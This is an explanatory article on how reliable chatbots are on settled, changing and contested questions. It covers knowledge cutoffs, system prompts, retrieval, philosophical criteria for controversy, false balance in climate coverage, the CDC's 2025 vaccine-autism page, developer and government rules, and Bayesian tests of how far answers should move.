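# How reliable chatbots are on settled and contested questions, and when their answers should change

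## How a chatbot arrives at an answer, and the kinds of question it is asked

A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. The model writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Search engines use the same kind of model to write the summaries that now often appear above the list of links.

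Some of the questions people ask chatbots have well-known answers, some had a different answer last month, and some are ones experts disagree about. Chatbots answer them all in much the same fluent prose. A person who asks the same question a month later may get a different answer because the world has changed, because the company has changed the system, or just by chance. To judge whether the new answer is better, it helps to know what kind of question it was and which part of the system could have changed.

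### How many people use chatbots for news and politics

Pew Research Center (2026) reported in June that about a quarter of Americans use a chatbot every day. Fewer use one for news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports Pew's latest finding that 15 percent of US adults got news from a chatbot at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9 percent in 2025. Another 20 percent rarely did, and 65 percent never did. Other polls give higher numbers, including one from March 2026, cited in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026), in which 46 percent of Americans had used AI for news at least occasionally. Wording probably accounts for much of the gap, since "AI" covers more than chatbots and Pew's own figure rises to 35 percent if it includes people who answered "rarely".

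AI summaries in search results reach far more people, most of whom were not trying to use a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77 percent of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes.

Worldwide, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent in a year, according to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the annual survey by Oxford's Reuters Institute. The share was 17 percent in the youngest age group and 5 percent in the oldest. Among these users, 42 percent ask follow-up questions about the news, and 33 percent ask the chatbot to assess whether a source is reliable. Across 27 markets, 9 percent of people used chatbots for news, but only 4 percent said they always or often clicked through to the original report. More than half of the users therefore usually see only the chatbot's version.

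Fewer people ask chatbots about elections. Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8 percent of US adults were doing so in mid-October, about three weeks before the midterms. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, 76 percent of these users wanted candidates' positions, 71 percent wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40 percent wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. Pew's sample included only 427 of these users, so each of these three percentages could be off by almost six points. Still, the people who wanted suggestions on how to choose make up about 3 percent of US adults, or several million people. In Britain, Metaxa and Engler note, 13 percent of eligible voters used chatbots for election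 information in the week before the 2024 general election.

Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 US adults, found that 63 percent were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them pick a candidate, and 56 percent never used one to learn about politics.

### What shapes an answer

A model's knowledge comes first from its training text, including books, web pages and news archives. During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit that text. The text stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and the model has seen little or nothing from after it. Cutoffs differ within one company. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026. A person who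 switched from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 that day could have got a new answer about events that spring, while Fable 5 would have kept giving the old one.

The developer then trains the model further in a stage called post-training, typically on examples of good replies and on ratings of the model's own attempts. This stage strongly influences the model's tone, which requests it declines, how much it hedges and whether it takes a side. Companies write down how they want their models to behave. For example, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. A new round of post-training can change an answer from one day to the next without teaching the model any new facts. Many companies note changes to their models, but Metaxa and Engler warn that unannounced adjustments are always possible.

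A developer can change how a chatbot answers without further training by editing its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's system prompt supplies the current date and encourages certain habits, and that the company revises it from time to time. Those revisions apply to the Claude website and phone apps but not to the API, the programming interface that outside software uses to reach the model. Someone who tests Claude through the API is therefore testing something slightly different from what the public uses.

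Anthropic publishes these system prompts. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) (the title is Indonesian, but the prompts are in English) contains three versions, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026. All three include the fact that Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May, so it can give these dates only because Anthropic wrote them into the prompt.

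The November version also adds a passage on helping people decide how to vote. The model may name a candidate who fits the views a user has described, but it may not fill out the whole ballot. A voter who asked the same question on 1 November and on 10 November could therefore have received noticeably different help from the same model. Metaxa and Engler point out that companies are inconsistent about disclosing such changes, so users of other chatbots may have no way to look them up.

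With retrieval, the system fetches web pages or documents while composing a reply and adds them to the model's input. This is how a model with an old cutoff usually gives recent news. The answer also depends on what the search returns, so a newly published page or a change in the ranking of old ones can change it. Retrieval does not run every time. In Claude's apps, users can turn web search on or off, so two people using the same model may get different answers, one current and one outdated.

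Memory makes a chatbot's answers differ from person to person. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a store of facts about each user in 2024, and most large competitors followed. Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, though it leaves out topics such as health or beliefs unless the user chooses to include them. If a user mentions that she is a nurse, the chatbot may later answer her question about vaccines in more technical terms than it would use with her neighbour.

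The last factor is chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. If, after "A laboratory accident is", the model gives "possible" a probability of 0.6 and "unlikely" 0.3, about six replies in ten will continue with "possible" and three in ten with "unlikely", and the rest of each reply will build on that word. Developers can adjust how strongly the selection favours the most likely word. But as long as some randomness remains, two different answers an hour apart are poor evidence that anyone has changed the system. Distinguishing a real change from chance requires asking the same question many times, as researchers who measure drift do.

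Many services also run filters that check the question or the reply and may block either. Some pass questions from one model to another. For example, when a user asks Claude Fable 5 about certain sensitive topics, Opus 5 may write the reply instead. Anthropic says this happens in under 5 percent of sessions on average.

### Sorting the questions

How worrying a changed answer should be depends on the question. A question is settled when the available evidence supports one answer so strongly that people who know the evidence do not seriously disagree. It is contested when informed people disagree because the evidence is incomplete or their values differ. Philosophers and developers draw this line in different places. What the wider public thinks is a separate matter and needs its own test. Whether the answer changes over time also needs its own test, since some questions have clear answers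 that go out of date.

| Question | Does the evidence settle it? | Does the public disagree? | Does the answer depend on the date? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Yes | Yes | No | Politically disputed fact |
| Who is pope? | Yes | No | Yes | Changing fact |
| Where did the virus behind COVID-19 come from? | Not so far | Yes | No, though new evidence may appear | Open empirical question |
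| Should abortion be legal? | No, not by itself | Yes | No | Value question |

Vaccines do not cause autism. Studies covering more than a million children have found no link, yet many people, some of them in government, still say there is one. This political dispute does not make the question contested in the sense used here.

The question of who is pope is easier until the office changes hands. Francis died on 21 April 2025 and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May, so for the seventeen days in between, the correct answer was that there was no pope.

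The question of where the COVID-19 virus came from differs from both. The main hypotheses are that it passed to people from animals or that it escaped during research. The origin is a fixed fact about the past, so only the evidence can change. Records from the first weeks of the outbreak might one day settle the question, and a good answer would then have to change.

Medical facts, such as the age at which a fetus can survive outside the womb, are relevant to whether abortion should be legal, but no discovery would settle the question. Two people who agree on all the medical facts can still weigh the claims of the fetus and of the woman differently.

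Some questions combine these features in other ways. The answer to whether violent crime has risen this year depends on the date, and crime statistics can largely settle it once they are complete, but people still argue about it along party lines. Questions about the same subject can also be of different kinds. On abortion, for example, someone might ask what the law should be, which is a value question, or what the law is in Ohio this month, which is a factual question whose answer changes.

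### When an answer changes

An update is a change of answer that follows a change in the world or in the evidence. A chatbot that named Francis as pope in March 2025 and Leo XIV in June had updated its answer. Drift is a change of answer over time that no such change explains, as when "vaccines do not cause autism" becomes "the evidence is mixed" a month later without any new study. A stale answer was once correct but is now wrong because of later events, such as "Francis" in June 2025. A factual error is a statement that conflicts with the record or with settled evidence at the time it is made, such as "the cardinals elected Leo XIV in 2024".

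These categories overlap. "The pope is Francis" was both stale and a factual error in June 2025. "As of August 2023, the pope was Francis" remains true, and it was the best answer a model with Opus 3's cutoff could give without a search. Anthropic asks for roughly this in the Opus 5 prompt. On questions such as who holds an office, the model should give its latest information, add that it may be out of date and point the user to web search. Drift can also improve an answer. If retraining removes an old mistake about vaccines, the answer has drifted, because it changed when neither the world nor the evidence did.

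Framing is the choice of words, emphasis, order and omissions, and it can favour a side even when every statement is true. For example, one reply about abortion law may use "the unborn child" and another "the fetus", and both replies could be factually accurate.

### Several kinds of claim in one reply

Most replies of any length belong in more than one row of the table. Suppose a parent asks whether schools should require the measles vaccine. A reasonable reply might begin by stating that two doses prevent about 97 percent of cases, which is settled, and that the vaccine does not cause autism, which is settled but politically disputed. It might then list the states that allow religious exemptions, which is a changing fact because a legislature or court may alter the list. How far vaccination rates would rise if a particular state ended its exemptions is an open empirical question. Whether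 protecting other children justifies overriding a parent's objection is a question of values, and the choice of "objection" or "refusal" in that sentence is a matter of framing.

A single score for the whole reply would hide most of this. The list of states could be out of date while the medical claims are correct, or every fact could be right while the last paragraph subtly favors one side. A month later, the list should be different if the law has changed, but the sentence about autism should be the same either way. Anthropic instructs Opus 5 to state settled facts plainly and not to add its own verdict on contested questions. To follow that instruction in a reply like this one, the model has to judge sentence by sentence which claims are settled and which are contested.

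## What makes a question contested, according to philosophers, developers and governments

Teachers had to sort settled claims from contested ones long before chatbots existed. When teaching topics such as evolution or abortion, they must decide whether to persuade students that a claim is true or false, or only to help them understand the competing views. Philosophers of education call the first approach directive teaching and the second non-directive teaching. They have argued over how to choose between them since at least 1981, when Robert Dearden published an article on controversial issues in the curriculum. Their tests apply fairly well to chatbots, although a chatbot, unlike a teacher, answers strangers of any age.

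### Public disagreement and reasonable disagreement

Under the behavioural criterion, a question is contested whenever a good number of people dispute the answer. A developer might like this test because anyone can apply it with an opinion poll, without ruling on who is right. Dearden rejected it. *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) quotes his complaint that even the shape of the Earth would become controversial once enough people asserted a counter-opinion, however groundless. Michael Hand, who defended Dearden's position in 2008, added that the test misses questions that have several defensible answers but are too remote from anyone's concerns to start an argument. It would be odd to teach those as settled.

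Public disagreement is still useful because it shows what readers need explained. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, argues that a teacher should bring up a discredited belief if students hold it or are close to holding it. Otherwise she should leave it alone, since merely asking whether the Holocaust happened, for example, suggests there is some doubt.

Dearden preferred an epistemic criterion, one based on knowledge and reasons. He called a question controversial when "contrary views can be held without those views being contrary to reason". By reason he meant the public knowledge, critical standards and methods of verification that people have developed so far. A question's status can therefore change as knowledge grows, even if the facts stay the same. For example, whether continents drift was contested in 1920 but is settled now.

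Hand argues for this criterion from the purpose of education, which he takes to be rational thought and action. He says that if a teacher stays neutral on everything people dispute, students will learn that beliefs rest on agreement instead of evidence. Tillson is unconvinced, because when a maths teacher withholds an answer, students assume she wants them to work it out, not that there is no answer. He bases his own defence of the criterion on what is at stake. He imagines a heavy smoker who learns that he has lung cancer, probably caused by smoking. The man protests that nobody had warned him, and the doctor replies that he never asked. Tillson thinks people who know such things have a duty to volunteer them, but he defends the criterion only for claims where being misinformed would make a large difference to someone's life. Many of the health questions people ask chatbots involve such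 claims.

The problem with the epistemic criterion is that somebody must decide which views are contrary to reason. Hand (2007), in *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?*, applied it to whether homosexual acts are morally wrong. According to the Philosophy of Education Society of Great Britain's *Reading Task* (2026), he examined three arguments that they are, found none rationally defensible, and concluded that teachers should encourage students to see such acts as morally acceptable. Anders and Shudak applied the same criterion to same-sex marriage, a closely related question, and counted it as controversial, along with abortion and gun rights, because people have reached opposing positions on it by reasoned thought. The criterion provides no way to tell whose reading of the arguments is right. Its defenders can reply that any test needs a judge, and that a judge of arguments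 at least has to give reasons that others can check.

Hand's conclusion also shows that moral questions, like factual ones, can be settled under the epistemic criterion. A moral question is settled if every argument on one side fails, whatever the public thinks, and most people accept this about slavery.

Some philosophers prefer a political criterion, under which a moral question is contested when the public values of a liberal democracy, such as basic rights, leave the answer open. Hand objects that the distinction between public and private matters exists to limit what a state may force on people, and that teaching is not force. Schools, for example, encourage healthy eating even though what people eat is a private matter. Anders and Shudak add that public values change, as they did on divorce, which was once considered plainly wrong, then disputed, then acceptable. Hand's objection is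 weaker for a company whose chatbot talks with a large share of a country's voters, because influence on that scale starts to resemble the kind of power that the distinction exists to limit.

### Leaving it to the experts

Anders and Shudak propose calling a question controversial if it matters in students' lives and experts in the relevant fields dispute the answer.

Tillson's reasons for deferring to experts are mostly practical. Not even the physicists at the Large Hadron Collider can check all the evidence behind an experiment there, so they rely on colleagues in other specialities. Agreement is also evidence in itself. Someone who has done a complicated sum will trust the result more if another person independently gets the same number.

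But experts have sometimes agreed and been wrong. Astronomers once put the Earth at the centre of the universe, and until the 1960s most geologists rejected the idea that continents move. Tillson allows that Darwin's theory may have counted as knowledge while his colleagues were still divided over it, but argues that teaching it as knowledge became reasonable only after other specialists had vindicated it. This reasoning suits chatbots, because a chatbot answering a question cannot run the decisive experiment, and far more dissenters have been wrong than right. Siding with dissenters would therefore cause far more errors than it prevented. A chatbot that follows consensus will still be late to recognise when a consensus is mistaken, but it can partly make up for this by telling the user how strong the agreement is and what evidence would overturn it.

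Anders and Shudak do not say how much dissent makes a question contested. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, cite studies that put agreement on human-caused climate change at 97 percent of the relevant scientists. In a large field, the other 3 percent is still enough people to supply television programs with guests every night.

Someone also has to pick the experts. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, suggests checks for laypeople, such as whether a scientist is honest and whether she responds to the evidence and arguments against her. Anders and Shudak suggest that students watch for assumptions an expert makes only to reach the conclusion he wants. These checks work better for science than for ethics, where no profession has the authority to decide how much each consideration should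 count.

Chatbot developers could also use Dearden's distinction between disputes in which the evidence is insufficient, disputes over how to weigh the considerations, disputes over which considerations are relevant, and disputes between whole worldviews. A good answer differs for each kind. On the origin of the COVID-19 virus, a chatbot can say which records are missing. On whether to build a dam that would flood a village, it can list the considerations that both sides accept and show that they weigh them differently. Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, thinks the whole debate over criteria rests on false assumptions and takes a pragmatic view instead. Some pragmatism is hard to avoid, since the same subject can involve several of Dearden's kinds of dispute at once.

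### Disputes over words such as "fairness"

People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about what a word means. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gave the example of a picture. Two people who disagree about whether it is painted in oils or tempera can settle the question by having the paint examined, because they agree on what those words mean. Examining the paint won't settle whether the picture is a work of art if they disagree about what counts as one.

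Gallie imagined a championship with no points and no referees. Each team bowls in its own style, one relying on speed and another on direction, and its supporters call it "the champions" because they think it plays the game best. The supporters can all give good reasons, but there is no rule for deciding between them.

He set out seven conditions for a concept of this sort. The word must express approval of some achievement. The achievement must have several parts that people can rank differently, and it must be open to change that nobody can predict. Each side must know that others contest its use of the word and have some appreciation of their reasons. All sides must accept the authority of a common model, as the supporters in his example all admire an earlier way of playing. Finally, it must be plausible that their rivalry helps sustain the achievement.

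Democracy is one of his examples. Some people think it is mainly the power to remove a government, others equal access to office, and others constant participation by citizens. He thought social justice had only two main versions. In one, people receive what they have earned. In the other, people cooperate and share the product so that everyone who takes part has a decent life.

People disagree about what "fairness" means in much the same way. Suppose a user asks whether a flat income tax is fair. A chatbot takes a side if it answers yes because it defines fairness as equal rates, or no because it defines fairness as equal sacrifice. It can instead explain both definitions and still state exactly what a household on a given income would pay.

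Gallie argued that people in such disputes are arguing about the same idea because they share a common model. He was answering the objection that they are using one word for two ideas and could end the quarrel by defining their terms. Socialists and liberals, for example, both claim to know what justice requires, and neither would be satisfied with a separate word for their own version. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, finds Gallie's original thesis obscure and notes that scholars have read it in diverging ways. The label "essentially contested" is also easy to overuse. Economists argue about when a recession began, but "recession" is not a term of praise, and they can settle the matter by agreeing on a definition.

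### False balance

A reporter who treats a settled question as contested produces false balance. The best-known study of this, *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), examined how four leading US newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. Boykoff and Boykoff drew a random sample of 636 articles from the 3,543 they found. When they categorized articles independently in a pilot test, they agreed 93 percent of the time.

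Of the sampled articles, 340 dealt with whether human activity contributes to warming. In 179 of them (53 percent), reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that it does and the view that natural variation explains all the warming. Another 120 presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, which the researchers considered closest to the science. Twenty-one emphasised doubt, and 20 presented only the human contribution. Coverage in 1988 and 1989 had mostly stressed the human role. The balanced style became dominant from 1990, as the issue became more political and a small group of sceptics learned how to get press coverage.

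Industry groups understood how useful this was. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a plan, leaked in 1998, in which opponents of climate action proposed to recruit and train sympathetic scientists and to measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. The same strategy would work on a chatbot that followed the behavioural criterion.

The study has weaknesses. It also coded 367 articles on what to do about warming, found 78 percent of them balanced, and called this biased too. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) fairly objects that this confuses scientific findings with views about what people ought to do. Scientists can establish that emissions warm the planet, but whether to cut them by law or by voluntary agreement depends partly on how people value costs now against harm later, so giving space to both sides was reasonable. The scientific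 evidence also grew stronger during the period. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that the study used as its benchmark, still thought natural variation might account for much of the warming observed so far, so a balanced article from that year was a much smaller mistake than one from 2002.

Newspapers have since improved. McAllister and colleagues, who include one of the original authors, sampled 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of the 2,662 articles on the causes of climate change, they judged 2,397 (90 percent) accurate and 150 (6 percent) falsely balanced. Another 113 denied or played down the human role. The two samples are not strictly comparable, since the later one includes letters and editorials and leaves out two of the four original newspapers, but the improvement is too large for these differences to explain all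 of it. McAllister and colleagues also object that people still cite the 2004 figures as evidence about the present.

Wikipedia's editors follow a rule called due weight. An article should cover all the significant views that reliable sources have published, and give each one space in proportion to its prominence in those sources. A view's popularity with the public or the editors does not count. The article on the Earth therefore does not present the flat-Earth theory as a rival account, though the theory has its own article. The rule is a graded version of the expert criterion, so a minority view can get a sentence, whereas a yes-or-no test would give it half the page or nothing. The rule works only as well as the editors' judgement of which sources are reliable, which they argue about constantly.

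### The CDC changes its page on vaccines and autism

A chatbot could repeat what official bodies say. A national health agency, for example, employs experts, reads the studies and publishes a conclusion in plain language. Repeating that conclusion works well for most medical questions, but in November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) showed how this approach can fail.

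For years, the CDC said on its webpage about vaccines and autism that research showed "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", according to HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025). On 19 November, the agency revised the page to say that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence, arguing that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that vaccines given to infants cause it. The agency added that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link, as Good Morning America reported, and that the health department was conducting a comprehensive assessment of the causes of autism.

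The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk. Newser's *CDC Adds Asterisk to Page on Autism, Vaccines* (2025) reports that before his confirmation as health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had assured Senator Bill Cassidy, whose vote he needed, that the CDC would not remove such statements from its website. Kennedy, who has long questioned the safety of vaccines, told The New York Times that he had ordered the change himself.

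The CDC had raised its standard of proof, although the evidence on vaccines and autism had not changed. Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) quotes the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, who counted more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, and said that they clearly show no link. No study can rule out every possible effect, however small or rare, so under the CDC's new standard nobody could say that anything, including bread, does not cause autism. Scientists ordinarily say there is "no link" when large studies show that any effect would have to be too small to detect among millions of children.

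On 26 November, a group of national autism and disability organisations jointly called the CDC's new claim false in AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC's Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025). In December, a World Health Organization committee on vaccine safety reviewed the research again and reaffirmed that vaccines do not cause autism. Some autism researchers no longer trust the CDC as a source, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*.

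The criteria give a chatbot different instructions here:

| Criterion | Is it contested whether vaccines cause autism? | What a chatbot following it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Yes, and more so since a government agency joined the dispute | "People disagree", with both sides |
| Epistemic | No, since "not ruled out" is no reason to believe in a link | "No" |
| Expert consensus | No | "No" |
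| Word of the US agency | No until 19 November 2025, yes afterwards | "No", then "studies have not ruled it out" |

The political criterion does not apply here, because it concerns moral questions. A chatbot in the last row would have changed its answer overnight without any new evidence, which is drift, and would have had no way to choose between the CDC and the World Health Organization. The epistemic and expert criteria work much better. Official statements can still give a chatbot evidence of what experts think, provided it compares them with other bodies' statements and with the research behind them.

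Unlike the medical answer, the correct answer to what the CDC says about vaccines and autism changed on 19 November, when "it says there is no link" became out of date. A chatbot with a knowledge cutoff before that date could get the CDC's position wrong while answering the medical question correctly. A chatbot that retrieved the new page could report the CDC's position correctly but get the medical question wrong, particularly if its search tool ranked government health sites near the top. A good reply to a worried parent would say that vaccines do not cause autism, mention that the CDC's website now says otherwise, and explain why that change did not reflect new research.

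### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's main rulebook for Claude. The company uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave, though it admits that Claude will not always live up to it. Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". This consensus criterion covers values as well as facts, so a moral question on which people agree, such as whether slavery was wrong, does not call for a survey of views.

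The phrase leaves open whose consensus counts. Experts are the obvious candidates for empirical questions. For moral questions, it might be philosophers, Americans or everyone alive, and these groups would give different answers on homosexuality, for example. Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Askell and colleagues explain that Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, even though this makes Claude somewhat less predictable, and they expect to revise the document. Outsiders therefore have little basis for checking whether Claude sorted a question correctly.

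OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, was more reserved. Its default behaviours included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. A chatbot that took the second instruction literally could hardly correct a parent who believed that vaccines cause autism. In February 2025, OpenAI announced a major revision in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). It grouped its guidance on objectivity under the heading "Seek the truth together" and asked its models to give critical feedback where appropriate. Objectivity became a default that users can override, for instance by asking for a one-sided essay.

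TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the central idea of the objectivity rule as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources" without an editorial stance. This is close to Wikipedia's rule. OpenAI also told the model to give each view attention in proportion to its support, and to speak plainly where the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side. On moral questions, the model was to give context without taking a stance, except on matters such as genocide and slavery. The 2025 rules combine the epistemic criterion with deference to reliable sources. They include no guidance on how to recognise a reliable source, or on what to do when one stops being reliable, as the CDC's page did nine months later.

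Other large developers have published less. Google has said that its chatbot should offer multiple perspectives on topics that primary-source facts or expert consensus can't easily settle, which is again an expert criterion. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it wrote that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics and that it wanted Llama to present both sides of a contentious issue. This is the behavioural criterion, because an issue is contentious whenever enough people fight about it. Meta did not explain how Llama should avoid false balance. In 2025, xAI published instructions telling its chatbot Grok to look for sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased. xAI included no test for when a question is settled.

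### The US government's rules

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, although a company may prefer to build one model for both the government and the public. Agencies may buy only models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards ideological dogmas, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as one. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

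In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the two principles. Agencies must write them into their contracts for language models and obtain basic documentation from sellers, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. They must also give users a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to change their purchasing procedures.

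The truth-seeking principle is close to the epistemic criterion. The neutrality principle depends more on what officials say, because the president chose which ideas to call dogma, and many Americans would disagree with his choice. Neither the order nor the guidance gives a method for telling a contested question from a settled one.

If a federal employee asks a purchased chatbot whether vaccines cause autism, a truthful model that respects scientific inquiry has to say no. But the health department, which is one of the buyers, has published a different answer on the CDC's page and described it as "gold standard, evidence-based science". An official could therefore report the correct answer as biased. The rules do not specify whether the evidence or the department should prevail, and a seller who wants to keep the contract has a reason to prefer a vague answer.

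### Whether a chatbot can be neutral at all

Critics of all these rules argue that full neutrality is impossible. TechRadar's writer cites an example from the 2025 Model Spec, under which a model asked "Don't all lives matter?" should confirm that they do and add that people who rejected the premise of the Black Lives Matter movement have used the phrase. The writer expects some readers to resent any added context, and others to object that the model never explains what the premise was. Leaving the context out would also be an editorial decision, because the program would still be choosing which facts to include.

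This is true, but it does not make every answer equally slanted. When Boykoff and Boykoff accused newspapers of bias, they conceded that no absolute standard of undistorted reporting exists. They instead measured how far coverage departed from a stated benchmark, the consensus of climate scientists. Anyone who accepts that benchmark can check the result, though readers are free to reject it. A developer could likewise publish its standard for contested questions and let outsiders measure how far the chatbot's answers depart from it.

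Another reply is to give up neutrality openly. The philosophers Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith recommend that teachers say which position they find most reasonable, give their reasons, and invite students to think about why they might be wrong. Tillson's main worry about this "soft-directive" teaching is that it sounds the same whatever the subject. A teacher who used it for everything would present the claim that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs with the same confidence as the claim that dinosaurs existed. Chatbots are prone to this, because a model can easily learn to attach the same polite hedge to every answer. Tillson also points out that teachers convey a lot without arguing, by nodding at one student's remark and raising an eyebrow at another's. A chatbot can do the same by writing "experts have found" before one claim and "some people say" before another.

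## The arguments for keeping answers stable and for updating them

Sorting a question as settled or contested does not show whether a chatbot was right to change its answer. Medical advice on peanuts, for example, has reversed. In 2000, American paediatricians told parents of babies at high risk of peanut allergy to keep peanut away from them until the age of three. A trial published in 2015 found that such babies were much less likely to become allergic if they ate peanut regularly from their first year, and the official advice changed. A chatbot that parents ask about this could be in any of four positions:

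| | The answer changed | The answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| The world or the evidence changed | Justified update: "wait until three" before the trial, "start in the first year" after the new advice | Stale answer: still "wait until three" in 2026 |
| Neither changed | Drift: back to "wait until three" next month, with no new study | Proper stability: "start in the first year" this month and next |

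Applying the table takes some judgement. Researchers publish new studies every week, but most are too small to change a conclusion, so an answer that ignores them is not stale. A chatbot can also change its answer too much in response to good evidence. And its search tool may find a leaflet from 2000 that it missed yesterday. What doctors know has not changed, so if the chatbot changes its answer because of the leaflet, the answer has drifted.

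### How far new evidence should move an answer

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, can be used to calculate how much a chatbot should change its estimate when new evidence arrives. Suppose that before a trial's results come out, a chatbot puts the probability that a new drug prevents migraines at 0.7. The probability of a positive result is 0.6 if the drug works and 0.2 if it does not.

In 1,000 cases like this one, the drug would work in 700, and the trial would be positive in 420 of those. It would also be positive in 60 of the 300 cases where the drug does not work. After a positive result, the probability that the drug works is therefore 420 out of 480, or 0.875. The other 520 trials are negative, and the drug works in 280 of those cases, so a negative result lowers the probability to about 0.54.

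Before the trial reports, a positive result has a probability of 0.48. Weighting each later probability by its chance of occurring gives 0.48 × 0.875 + 0.52 × 0.538 = 0.70, which is the probability the chatbot started with. Whatever the evidence, the weighted average of the possible later probabilities equals the current one. If a forecaster expected her probability to average 0.80 next month, she would have reason to say 0.80 today. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

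A predictable trend in a chatbot's answers is therefore a sign of error. If a chatbot hedged more about vaccine safety with every release, and outsiders could predict that the next release would hedge even more, then either the current answer would be too confident or the next one would be too cautious.

A steady trend in a single answer proves much less. For example, each quiet day should slightly raise the probability that a ceasefire will last until the end of the month, while one attack would drop it to zero. Most of the changes will therefore be upward even if the forecaster makes no mistakes. The changes should average out to zero only across many questions. The claim also has to stay the same, so a claim about something that can change needs a fixed date, as in "Leo XIV was pope on 1 June 2025".

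*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looked for predictable changes in six language models' views as they reasoned about a question. Another model rated how strongly the text at each step supported the claim, from 0 to 1. The researchers then checked whether the starting number predicted the change, which it would not for a Bayesian. When the models reasoned step by step, views that started high tended to rise further in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. The effect was almost three times as strong on opinions from a Reddit debating forum as on forecasting questions. On the forum questions, a view that started at 0.9 moved about 0.05 further upward at each step than one that started at 0.4. On forecasting questions, predictions tended to be less accurate when the effect was stronger.

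The models in that study, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and they received no new evidence while they reasoned. Models that do receive new evidence often make the opposite mistake and overreact to it. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), Qwen3-32B forecast the next values of six types of randomly generated series. In all six, when it revised a forecast upward, the new forecast tended to be too high. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (2026), Akke, Yang and colleagues had five newer models choose chemistry and biology experiments in batches and see the results. The models overreacted to new results, and their views changed most after the first batch.

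Akke and colleagues note that earlier studies found entrenchment where models had plenty of background knowledge but no data, and overreaction where they had weak data but no useful background. Their own models had both background knowledge and data, and overreacted. A chatbot may stick to its initial answer when it answers from memory but give too much weight to a news article it has just retrieved.

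### A test for too much movement

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derived a second property of Bayesian beliefs. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1−p), which is 0.25 when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1. For a Bayesian, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The migraine example gives these figures:

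| Trial result | Chance | New probability | Squared change | p(1−p) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.48 | 0.875 | 0.031 | 0.109 |
| Negative | 0.52 | 0.538 | 0.026 | 0.249 |
| Weighted average | | 0.70 | 0.028 | 0.182 |

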